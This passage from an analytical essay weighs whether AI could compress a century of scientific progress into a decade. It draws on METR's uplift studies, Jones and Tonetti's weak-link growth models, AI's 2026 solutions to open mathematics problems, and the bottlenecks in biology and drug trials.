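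The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, this is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. It is weaker evidence about r, because r describes what would happen if computing power weren't growing, and Anthropic's was growing throughout.

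Controlled experiments would give cleaner results, but they have become hard to run. A METR trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20 per cent slower. METR began another trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. Many programmers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and those who expected AI to help them most were presumably the most likely to refuse. Programmers running several agents at once also couldn't reliably report how long each task had taken.

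METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes getting round the first problem by letting everybody use AI but assigning them different models. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

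That is a large gain from newer models alone, but it comes from a pilot with a single task whose result a computer can measure. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also measured hours of human work, and saving a researcher 3.6 hours doesn't mean that the experiment finishes 3.6 hours sooner.

### What the larger claim needs from the loop

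MacAskill and Moorhouse intend their argument for a century of progress in a decade to hold without an accelerating loop, and their conservative case leaves one out. That case still assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year, which takes a growing amount of research. A loop with r below 1 could supply that research if computing power keeps growing.

If software improves by s doublings a year and computing power by c doublings, the AI workforce grows by s + c doublings. In the long run this buys r × (s + c) doublings of software, so software progress settles at

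s = c × r / (1 − r)

When computing power doubles every year, an r of 0.57 is enough for the 2.5-fold improvement in the conservative case. The table shows how much ordinary progress the decade after parity would contain at other values of r, all too low for the loop to accelerate. It uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's values of λ and β for technology as a whole, and assumes that AI does all AI research and that the need for experiments and equipment doesn't slow that research.

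| r for AI software | Computing power doubles every year | Better chips only (1.5 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 162 years | 78 years |
| 0.5 | 246 years | 121 years |
| 0.7 | 460 years | 238 years |

Only one of the six results is less than a century of progress. It is for the case where spending on chips stays flat and AI software is as hard to improve as technology in general. Ho and Whitfill's evidence makes the second condition unlikely.

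An accelerating loop would mainly make the compressed century arrive sooner. A compressed century needs research effort to grow about 1,000-fold over ten years. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software improves about 360-fold in a year and a half. If all of that improvement went into running more copies of the AI, it would provide most of the required growth without new chips. In the conservative case, the same increase takes more than three and a half years and many more chips. The loop could also start before parity. AI research is mostly digital and has clear measures of success, so companies may automate it before chemistry or medicine. AI could then reach parity in those fields years earlier than present trends suggest.

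## Weak links: tasks that stay slow while others speed up

The estimates of progress after parity mostly assume that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of anything else that research needs. Many growth economists think this assumption is wrong. They argue that both research and production contain weak links, which are slow but essential tasks that limit total output however fast the other tasks become.

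*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) retells Charles Jones's standard example of a weak link, the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed, and better engines would not have saved it. In most work, a weak link does less damage. A restaurant with a superb cook and a slow waiter still serves some meals. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Whenever it is below 1, the slow tasks limit total output, no matter how much the other tasks speed up.

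### What perfect software would add

Suppose a decorator spends a third of her working time driving between jobs and the rest painting. If driving took no time at all, she could do three jobs in the time she now needs for two. That is 1.5 times as much work, and no further improvement in cars could add to it. If a share s of the time goes to tasks that become instant, output rises to

1/(1 − s)

times its old level.

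For a whole economy, s is a share of spending rather than time. Jones points out that software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited perfect software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, might account for a third of GDP. Making it unlimited and perfect would then raise GDP by 50 per cent.

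These figures are correct only if the elasticity is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a general formula, in which σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

output multiple = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Gain from perfect software (s = 2%) | Gain from perfect cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
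| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 in their model, so the simple rule is more generous than they think is right. A century of ordinary TFP growth multiplies output by about 3.5. To match that by perfecting some tasks and leaving the rest unchanged, we would have to perfect 71 per cent of the economy at an elasticity of 0.5, and about 95 per cent at 0.3.

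The formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, which is unrealistic. People whose work AI took over could move into the remaining tasks, and some would find better ways of doing them. The software example is also a poor guide to AI, because the 2 per cent covers only what software does now. A program that could do a lawyer's job would take over work that national statisticians currently count as legal services.

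### Thinking and equipment in research

Research needs physical inputs (equipment, materials and manual work) as well as thinking. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine the two like this:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

S is research effort, C is thinking and P is physical inputs. The 0.7 is the share of American research spending that goes to labour. Economists call this kind of formula Cobb-Douglas, and its elasticity is exactly 1. Ten times as much thinking multiplies research effort by five, however many laboratories there are.

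Under this assumption, physical inputs are only a minor obstacle. If they don't grow at all, an immediate tenfold speed-up takes about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the growth in thinking they require over the decade from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That is a little low. If thinking doubles at parity and then grows smoothly, their own formula requires it to increase about 35,000-fold over the next ten years. But their conservative case has a ten-million-fold increase, which would still produce about 180 years of ordinary progress, compared with almost 300 if physical inputs didn't matter.

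An elasticity below 1 changes the result completely. The formula is then

S = (0.7 × C^ρ + 0.3 × P^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where C and P both start at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the thinking term is 0.7/C. As thinking grows without limit, this term shrinks to nothing, and research effort approaches 1/0.3, or 3.3 times its starting level. That is the decorator's rule again, with thinking as 70 per cent of the work. Because of the stepping-on-toes effect (λ = 0.75), 3.3 times the effort speeds progress up only about 2.5 times.

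The table below repeats this calculation for other elasticities, using MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for λ and β. For illustration, it assumes the world has unlimited thinking from the first day of the decade. The last column shows how fast physical inputs would have to grow to produce a century of progress in that decade.

| Elasticity | Ceiling on research effort | Ceiling on the pace of progress | Progress in ten years with fixed physical inputs | Growth in physical inputs needed for a century |
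|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 12 years | 107% a year |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 18 years | 90% a year |
| 0.7 | 17 times | 8.2 times | 41 years | 55% a year |
| 0.8 | 123 times | 37 times | 83 years | 14% a year |
| 1 | none | none | no limit | none |

The elasticity has to be above about 0.72 for progress to go ten times as fast, even briefly. A full century of progress in the decade requires a higher elasticity, above about 0.82, because ideas become harder to find along the way. Raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 0.8 doubles the amount of progress, and economists can rarely estimate an elasticity that precisely.

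Physical inputs wouldn't stay fixed, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong incentives to invest in equipment, and they expect people to move from thinking to running experiments, perhaps managed by AI scientists, until robots can take over. Some of this could happen quickly. If AI did the thinking for next to nothing, the 70 per cent of research budgets that now pays for labour could buy physical inputs instead, which at present prices would multiply them by 3.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on the pace of progress would then rise from 2.5 times to about 6 times, and the decade would contain 35 years of progress instead of 18.

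That switch can happen only once. Afterwards, physical inputs would still have to grow by 63 per cent a year to reach a century of progress, far faster than any country has ever expanded its factories and laboratories. Prices would probably rise too, since every research group would want the same microscopes at once.

The 70 per cent figure may also be too high, because much of the labour spending in research budgets pays people to handle samples, build apparatus and look after animals, which belongs with physical inputs. If thinking were only half of research, unlimited thinking would only double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the figure could instead be too low, because AI might also do some of the work that laboratories now buy in under headings other than labour.

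They also reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour designing the most useful experiments possible and analysing the results. In terms of the formula, they are claiming that thinking can replace equipment more easily than it seems to now. How far that is true depends on the field. A chemist with a good simulation can skip many syntheses, but a doctor testing whether a drug prevents dementia still has to wait for patients to age.

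### Evidence on the elasticity

The most direct estimate for research falls in the sensitive range. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated that the elasticity of substitution between research capital and research labour in the United States was 0.7 to 0.8 from 1968 to 2019. They measured research output by patent applications and got largely the same results with breakthrough patents or total factor productivity.

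With fixed physical inputs, that range implies 41 to 83 years of progress in the decade. If research budgets also switch from paying people to buying equipment, it implies 65 to 112 years. On this evidence, unlimited thinking alone would probably not produce a century of progress in a decade, but adding a moderate expansion of laboratories could.

This elasticity estimate is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the capital series is based on official investment figures that include all research spending, even researchers' pay, so it measures laboratories and instruments only roughly. Second, research capital per researcher only about doubled over the period. An elasticity that holds over that range may not hold when the ratio grows a thousandfold, just as past data on research effort can't rule out Trammell's logarithm.

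Growiec and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. They argue that finding ideas takes more and better equipment, and that the supply of equipment has lagged behind the supply of researchers, not that ideas themselves have become harder to find. If so, the fishing-out effect is weaker than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, which helps their case. But it would also mean that a shortage of equipment is already holding research back, even before AI adds millions of researchers who will need it too.

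Estimates for the whole economy are lower. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer work that finds 0.4 to 0.5 or 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to a labour shortage by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than the tasks themselves are. Other modellers choose higher values from similar evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that models of AI and growth usually put the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67.

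The looser measure is probably better for research, because over ten years scientists can change their methods as well as how much of each input they use. For example, they can replace a wind tunnel with a simulation. In AI research, estimates of how easily researchers can replace computing power range from not at all to very easily.

Jones and Tonetti also cite business spending on computers. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. Computers' share of American private business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. The fall is what an elasticity below 1 predicts, though it is weaker evidence about AI that could take over people's tasks.

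### Growth when the slow tasks remain

Over long periods, weak links also bring the growth rate of the whole economy closer to that of its slowest parts. When machines make a task very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on work that is still slow, such as nursing. Further improvements in the cheap task then matter less. American farming once employed a large part of the workforce and now produces less than 1 per cent of GDP, because farmers became so productive. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

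Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), which covers the automation of both production and research. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, AI that replaced people in generating ideas could in principle make growth infinite, but sectors that are hard to improve would keep it bounded. But if AI could do every task in both making goods and finding ideas, no slow tasks would remain, and growth could explode.

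Their paper describes what could happen but doesn't measure how likely it is. It takes the pace of automation as given and assumes that each machine performs its task equally well every year. Jones and Tonetti drop both assumptions and fit their model to American data.

In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm replaces people when a machine becomes cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and people mostly don't. This gives a simple breakdown:

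TFP growth = gains from people and other causes + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

For American private business since 1950, the figures are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

So nearly all TFP growth came from machines improving at tasks that people no longer did.

To get the 3.6 per cent, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast firms were automating tasks. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, which means that firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

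Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become so good at their fixed set of tasks that firms would have spent almost nothing on those tasks, and capital's share of income would have fallen to about zero instead of rising to 42 per cent.

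They call the use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and the result depends on it. If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the lower limit on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The result is less sensitive to the elasticity, since freezing automation removes at least 57 per cent of growth even with an elasticity of 0.1.

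The finding supports both sides. It suggests that better machines add little to growth if they keep doing the same tasks, which is the sceptics' point about AI that can only do part of a job. But it also implies that most modern growth has come from automation, so a technology that let machines take over the remaining tasks much faster should raise growth a great deal.

### Two futures

Jones and Tonetti run their model forward in two ways. In both, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, and people get better at their tasks by only 0.5 per cent a year.

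| | AI continues past patterns | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year, as in private business | 9.5 points a year, as in computer manufacturing |
| Economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but not for generations | income becomes infinite around 2060 |
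| If people always do 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

If AI continues past patterns, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be at today's growth rate. For about 75 years, incomes look almost the same whether or not machines eventually do every task, so we couldn't tell from income figures over the next few decades which long-run future we were heading for.

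When AI breaks with the past and machines eventually do everything, the model contains a compressed century. Income grows without limit in the last years before 2060, so the final decade contains far more than a century of growth. In this case, Jones and Tonetti disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about when a compressed century would come rather than whether it could. Jones and Tonetti's forecast is also about income, which depends on every slow task in the economy, including those unrelated to research.

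The most commonly quoted figures come from an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. That draft, dated 15 January 2026, put output 4 per cent above trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060, and warned that the numbers would change. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reproduces the January abstract, in which machines improve at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. The version of 29 March lowers this to 3 points. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that weak links delay explosive growth by 75 years. That agrees with the slow simulation in the March version but not with the fast one.

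Jones's simulation results have changed again since March. In slides from May, growth in the fast simulation reaches 13 per cent, compared with almost 10 per cent before.

### How fast people can remove the last weak links

The difference between the two futures comes mostly from how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate test for whether growth will explode if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero:

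(yearly improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of output

Growth explodes if the result is above 1. The result is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 0.98, with the automation rate of private business, and about 2 with the rate of computer manufacturing.

So the slow future is very close to the threshold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives private business a score of 1.3, and growth eventually explodes. Growth would still accelerate slowly at first, because a score just above 1 means a weak feedback loop. Even below the threshold, growth in the slow future approaches 19 per cent a year in the very long run. We can therefore learn much more from the model about the next fifty years than about where the economy ends up, and its projections for those years depend on an automation rate that AI might change.

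Coey (2026) replies to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objecting that decades of data are a good basis for extrapolating the past but can't capture what we have learned about AI in the last three to five years. AI may change numbers that the model treats as fixed, such as how much harder ideas become to find.

Coey also objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task in the same proportion. In a real economy, whoever removed a bottleneck would make a fortune, so inventors would concentrate on the slow tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this with a model in which machines improve at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are complements, firms direct more capital to the tasks with the least data, and automation eventually covers every task. But the objection is stronger for tasks that are slow because nobody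 has tried hard to automate them than for those that are slow by nature. Nurses and electricians are paid well enough that anyone who could build a machine to replace them would already profit from doing so.

Coey's other suggestions include treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow as fast as investment allows. That would remove the model's main limit on growth, which is the slow increase in human labour. Coey accepts that extensions are much easier to propose than to build, and nobody knows yet what the combined model would predict.

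Jones and Tonetti come closest to an answer in their simulation where AI breaks with the past. They accept that history may be the wrong guide and let machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. They regard their two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. This is only a partial answer because improvement is still equal across all tasks and AI still has no feedback loop of its own. Computer manufacturing also may not be the upper limit. At its automation rate of about 4 per cent a year, people would still do two thirds of today's human tasks after a decade. AI that could do any remote job would automate more than the other third in its first year or two of widespread use.

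The blog Bayesian Investor replied in July 2026 to what seems to be a later version of the paper, which uses an elasticity of 0.2. The blog forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest case, and attributes almost all the difference to robots. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people will probably still do for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires.

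That date is much more aggressive than anything in the evidence on AI research, which concerns work on a computer. Bayesian Investor also goes too far in arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. If energy or factory space became the scarce input, the elasticity would still determine how much that shortage held back everything else. But the scarce input could grow faster. People get better at their tasks by perhaps 0.5 per cent a year, while power stations and factories can multiply much faster if there are machines to build them.

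Weak links delay the benefits of a compressed century more than its dangers. Jones notes that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do enormous damage, and that someone who misused an AI with superhuman programming skills could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The first such attack could come while income was still growing at 2 or 3 per cent a year.

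## Experiments, trials and proofs: how far each field can speed up

Shortages of laboratories, patients or time hold back some fields of research more than others. They hold back mathematics least, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a fully written-out proof for almost nothing. If AI can speed up any science, mathematics should be the first, and AI did speed it up in 2026.

### Mathematics

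djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. Thirty-two fell in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Either AI systems found the solutions or people did with a lot of help from AI. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models.

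Fitting more than 34 years of solutions into half a year is at least a 68-fold speed-up. An older estimate gives a similar answer. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used a list of conjectures from Wikipedia and found that notable ones had a half-life of about 100 years, so half were still unproved a century after they were proposed. At that rate, solving 32 out of 100 would take about 56 years. AI Impacts warns that the half-life is probably distorted, since people may remember a conjecture because it stayed open for so long. Still, at least on this measure, mathematics has sped up by far more than the tenfold that MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim requires.

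The pace can't last, because mathematicians took generations to accumulate these famous problems. At 32 every six months, the other 68 would be solved in about 13 months, and they are presumably harder. AI companies also deliberately target famous problems, so the count probably overstates the speed-up on the ordinary questions that take up most of a mathematician's time.

OpenAI's model searched widely, trying about 4,000 open problems. On 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 of them, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 6 per cent of all the problems it tried, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. A typical result took about three hours of the computing that OpenAI sells to ordinary subscribers, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Counterexamples,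 which can be easier to find by brute search, made up only 21 per cent of the results. djbinder finds much the same share among AI solutions to the 300 most-mentioned problems, and a slightly higher share among human solutions over the past decade.

Problems also differ in importance, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes using mathematicians' opinions to sort open problems into tiers. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having several AI models compare them in pairs. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's release covered 90 of those 500, so the AI results aren't confined to problems that are merely famous. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 as open with some special cases solved, and a count of complete solutions leaves out that partial progress.

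Mathematicians may also learn more or less from a solved problem than they hoped. The best-known paper in the release proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but Leech and colleagues are unsure how original it was, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Other solutions look more inventive. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes his trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model had used it on two problems that he thought could not be further apart. A model trained on the whole literature can try every mathematician's tricks, whereas most mathematicians have only a few of their own.

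The release included theoretical computer science too. The fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, is used in everything from phones to medical scanners. For a signal of n points it takes about n × log n steps, and researchers had wondered for decades whether anything could beat it. The new algorithm takes about

n × (log n)^0.9999999999999

steps. For a billion points, ignoring constant factors, that saves less than a billionth of the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it soon and knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics helps the rest of science. If mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 solutions, he has no doubt that they could do new things with them, some of practical value. AI might do that work as well. Either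 way, it comes after the proof, and the count doesn't include it.

### What limits intelligence in biology

Dario Amodei used to work in biology, and his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years starts from what intelligence can't do. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a science that has run out of something else gains little from more intelligence. He lists five things it could run out of or run up against:

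| What limits research | Example | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow physical processes | Cells and animals grow at their own speed | Replace some animal experiments with tests on cells |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have more theories than data to choose between them | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another soon become unpredictable | Very little |
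| Human rules and habits | The law requires clinical trials | Improve trials, or make them less necessary |
| Physical law | A chip can hold only so many transistors | Nothing |

He expects these limits to hold AI back a great deal at first and less as AI finds ways round them.

He argues that biology could speed up tenfold because he thinks more than half of its progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. Examples include CRISPR, a method for editing genes, and mRNA vaccines. By his argument, if AI could make ten such discoveries a year, most of the rest of biology would speed up too.

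Amodei gives several reasons to think it could. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many of the discoveries came years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so money can't have been the main constraint. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

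The reasons are suggestive, but each has another explanation. Scientists who have made one big discovery get better laboratories and students, which help them make the next. CRISPR also looks more obvious now than it could have in the 1980s. Biologists worked out its purpose around 2005 by matching pieces of it to viral DNA, which required a large library of sequenced DNA, so part of the 25 years was spent waiting for data. The argument that many discoveries are independent seems the strongest. Sauer's trick is some evidence from another field that AI can connect results that specialists keep apart, though in mathematics a model can check within minutes whether the connection works.

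### The biologists' reply

Experiments take longer in biology. Niko McCarty, in a reply published by Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes but thinks the main bottlenecks are in the laboratory. Almost every experiment in molecular biology begins with copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which can take a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Ordering one human gene from a company costs several hundred dollars. The price of made-to-order DNA fell 200-fold between 2000 and about 2020 and has since levelled off or risen.

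The other difficulty is that biologists can predict so little. If they put a plant gene into *E. coli*, the bacterium they know best, they can't tell in advance whether the cell will make a working protein. *E. coli* has about 4,400 genes that code for proteins, and the function of hundreds of them is unknown. Cells can also compensate for a missing gene. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, 40 per cent died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. An AI system that had read every paper on Akt1 might not have predicted either outcome.

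The history of DNA sequencing supports the reply. Reading a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021, about 140,000 times less. Medicine gained a lot from this, but it did not advance thousands of times faster, because researchers could read the letters without knowing what they meant. This is the same kind of evidence as Jones's fact about computing power and American incomes, since in both cases one input became almost free and the others held back the result.

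Some delays can be cut. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, doubles every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as *E. coli*. Asimov Press suggests using it, or finding ways to copy DNA without living cells. The United States has more than half a million life scientists, so even a 10 per cent improvement in a common method would save millions of hours a year. AI could help find such improvements. It could also speed up analysis and planning, which often take longer than growing the cells. If each round of a project takes a week of cell growth and three weeks of analysis and planning, AI that did the analysis and planning instantly would make the project four times as fast, but any further gain would require faster cell growth.

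### One drug, from idea to approval

Drug development has most of the delays that Amodei lists. The table gives rounded figures for a typical new drug, though individual drugs vary widely.

| Step | Time | Drugs that pass | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, designing a molecule, testing it in cells and animals | 5 years | Very few | Design faster, and try many more molecules |
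| Phase 1: is it safe in a few dozen people? | 2 years | 50% | Predict which molecules are toxic |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work in a few hundred patients? | 3.5 years | 30% | Choose better targets and patients |
| Phase 3: does it beat existing treatment in a large group? | 3.5 years | 60% | Find drugs that work well enough for smaller trials |
| Review by the regulator | 1 year | 90% | Prepare and check the documents |

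Developing a drug takes about 15 years, and only 8 per cent of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach patients. If AI did the first step instantly and changed nothing else, development would still take 10 years, which is the whole of the compressed decade.

Running more trials in parallel would bring more drugs, but none of them sooner. Drugs already in development would keep arriving at the usual rate until AI's first designs got through. If development takes L years, then to fit a century of new drugs into the decade, approvals after that have to run at

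(100 − L) / (10 − L)

times the usual rate. With L at 1 year, the answer is 11 times. At 5 years it is 19 times and at 8 years 46 times. At 10 years, no number of parallel trials is enough. The length of development therefore matters more than how many drugs AI can invent.

Amodei expects about one year. He argues that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to tell such a small benefit from chance. The arithmetic supports him. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit, a simple trial needs roughly

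16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the benefit divided by the usual spread between patients. A small benefit of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group. If the drug works three times as well, 44 are enough.

A more effective drug needs fewer patients to show that it works, but its safety is no easier to test. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people. Regulators may accept the risk of missing such a side effect in a drug that cures a deadly cancer, but they are much less likely to accept it in one that healthy people take for decades to slow ageing. New drugs also have to beat existing ones. If AI finds a very good treatment in the third year, every later one has to show a smaller improvement over it, which takes a larger trial.

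Amodei's main example of speed is the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which won approval in nine months and, he thinks, could have won it in two. The trials were fast partly because the vaccines worked extremely well and partly because so many people were catching the disease. Pfizer's main trial had about 43,000 participants and had its result after 170 of them had fallen ill, which took less than four months. Testing whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's takes years however well the drug works, because healthy volunteers develop the disease slowly. Researchers could shorten such trials if they had an early sign, such as a blood test, that reliably predicted who would become ill, and Amodei wants one for ageing. But to find out whether a sign is reliable, researchers need at least one study that follows people until they fall ill, unless old medical records and stored blood samples already contain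 the answer.

AI might help most by reducing failures. Of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 50 enter phase 2, 15 enter phase 3 and 8 reach patients. Most of those that drop out in phase 2 had worked in animals but failed in people. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate to 60 per cent, twice as many of the 100 would reach patients. If every step had a pass rate of 90 per cent, 66 would reach patients, about eight times as many as now but still short of the 11-fold increase that Amodei's one-year timetable would need. It would also mean 81 phase 3 trials instead of 15, so hospitals would have to find many more patients unless the trials shrank.

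### How scientists use AI now

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 looked at what scientists do with AI today. An AI company ran each of them, largely on its own product.

The most useful study on bottlenecks is Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), conducted with a research group at MIT. It analysed 15 million interactions with Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is a gain of about 16 per cent.

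Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports, from an interview with Codreanu, that nearly half of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it this way. In the same survey, 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as the theory of weak links predicts. The study didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, although Codreanu suspects that many are worth testing. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which could mean more results but fewer of the rare discoveries that Amodei is counting on.

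OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covered keener users. It analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics who had signed up for a free research version of ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of the roughly 250 academics who also answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

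That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts anyone who expected even a small speed-up. The question was about an imaginary discovery that would take ten years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). About half of those surveyed expected discoveries to come three to six years sooner, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. If they were thinking of the same ten-year discovery, it would take four to seven years, a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.5 times. So even scientists who like AI enough to sign up mostly expect far less than a tenfold acceleration, though they may not have been imagining AI that could do their whole job.

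They also estimated that AI already lets them finish research tasks almost twice as fast. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it. METR's early trial with programmers supports his claim, because the programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) comes closest to an estimate for each field. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) explains the method. An AI model sorted 207,049 research sessions from August and September into 7,262 kinds of research task, and Anthropic compared the results with how much time researchers spend on each kind. It also surveyed 528 researchers. Gathering data takes up 28.6 per cent of research time but accounted for only about 12 per cent of the sessions. The researchers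 surveyed most wanted help with gathering data and coming up with ideas.

Anthropic then used an economic model to estimate how much more research each field could produce. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) gives the figures:

| Assumption | Computational fields | Laboratory fields |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses today's AI wherever it can help | about 2 times in statistics and computer science | 1.4 times in chemistry |
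| AI does 75% of all non-physical work | 7 to 8 times in statistics and computer science | 2 to 3 times |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

The first row is a hypothetical case in which a whole field uses AI to the full and hands over a median of 38 per cent of researchers' hours to it. Anthropic presents all three rows as scenarios, not forecasts.

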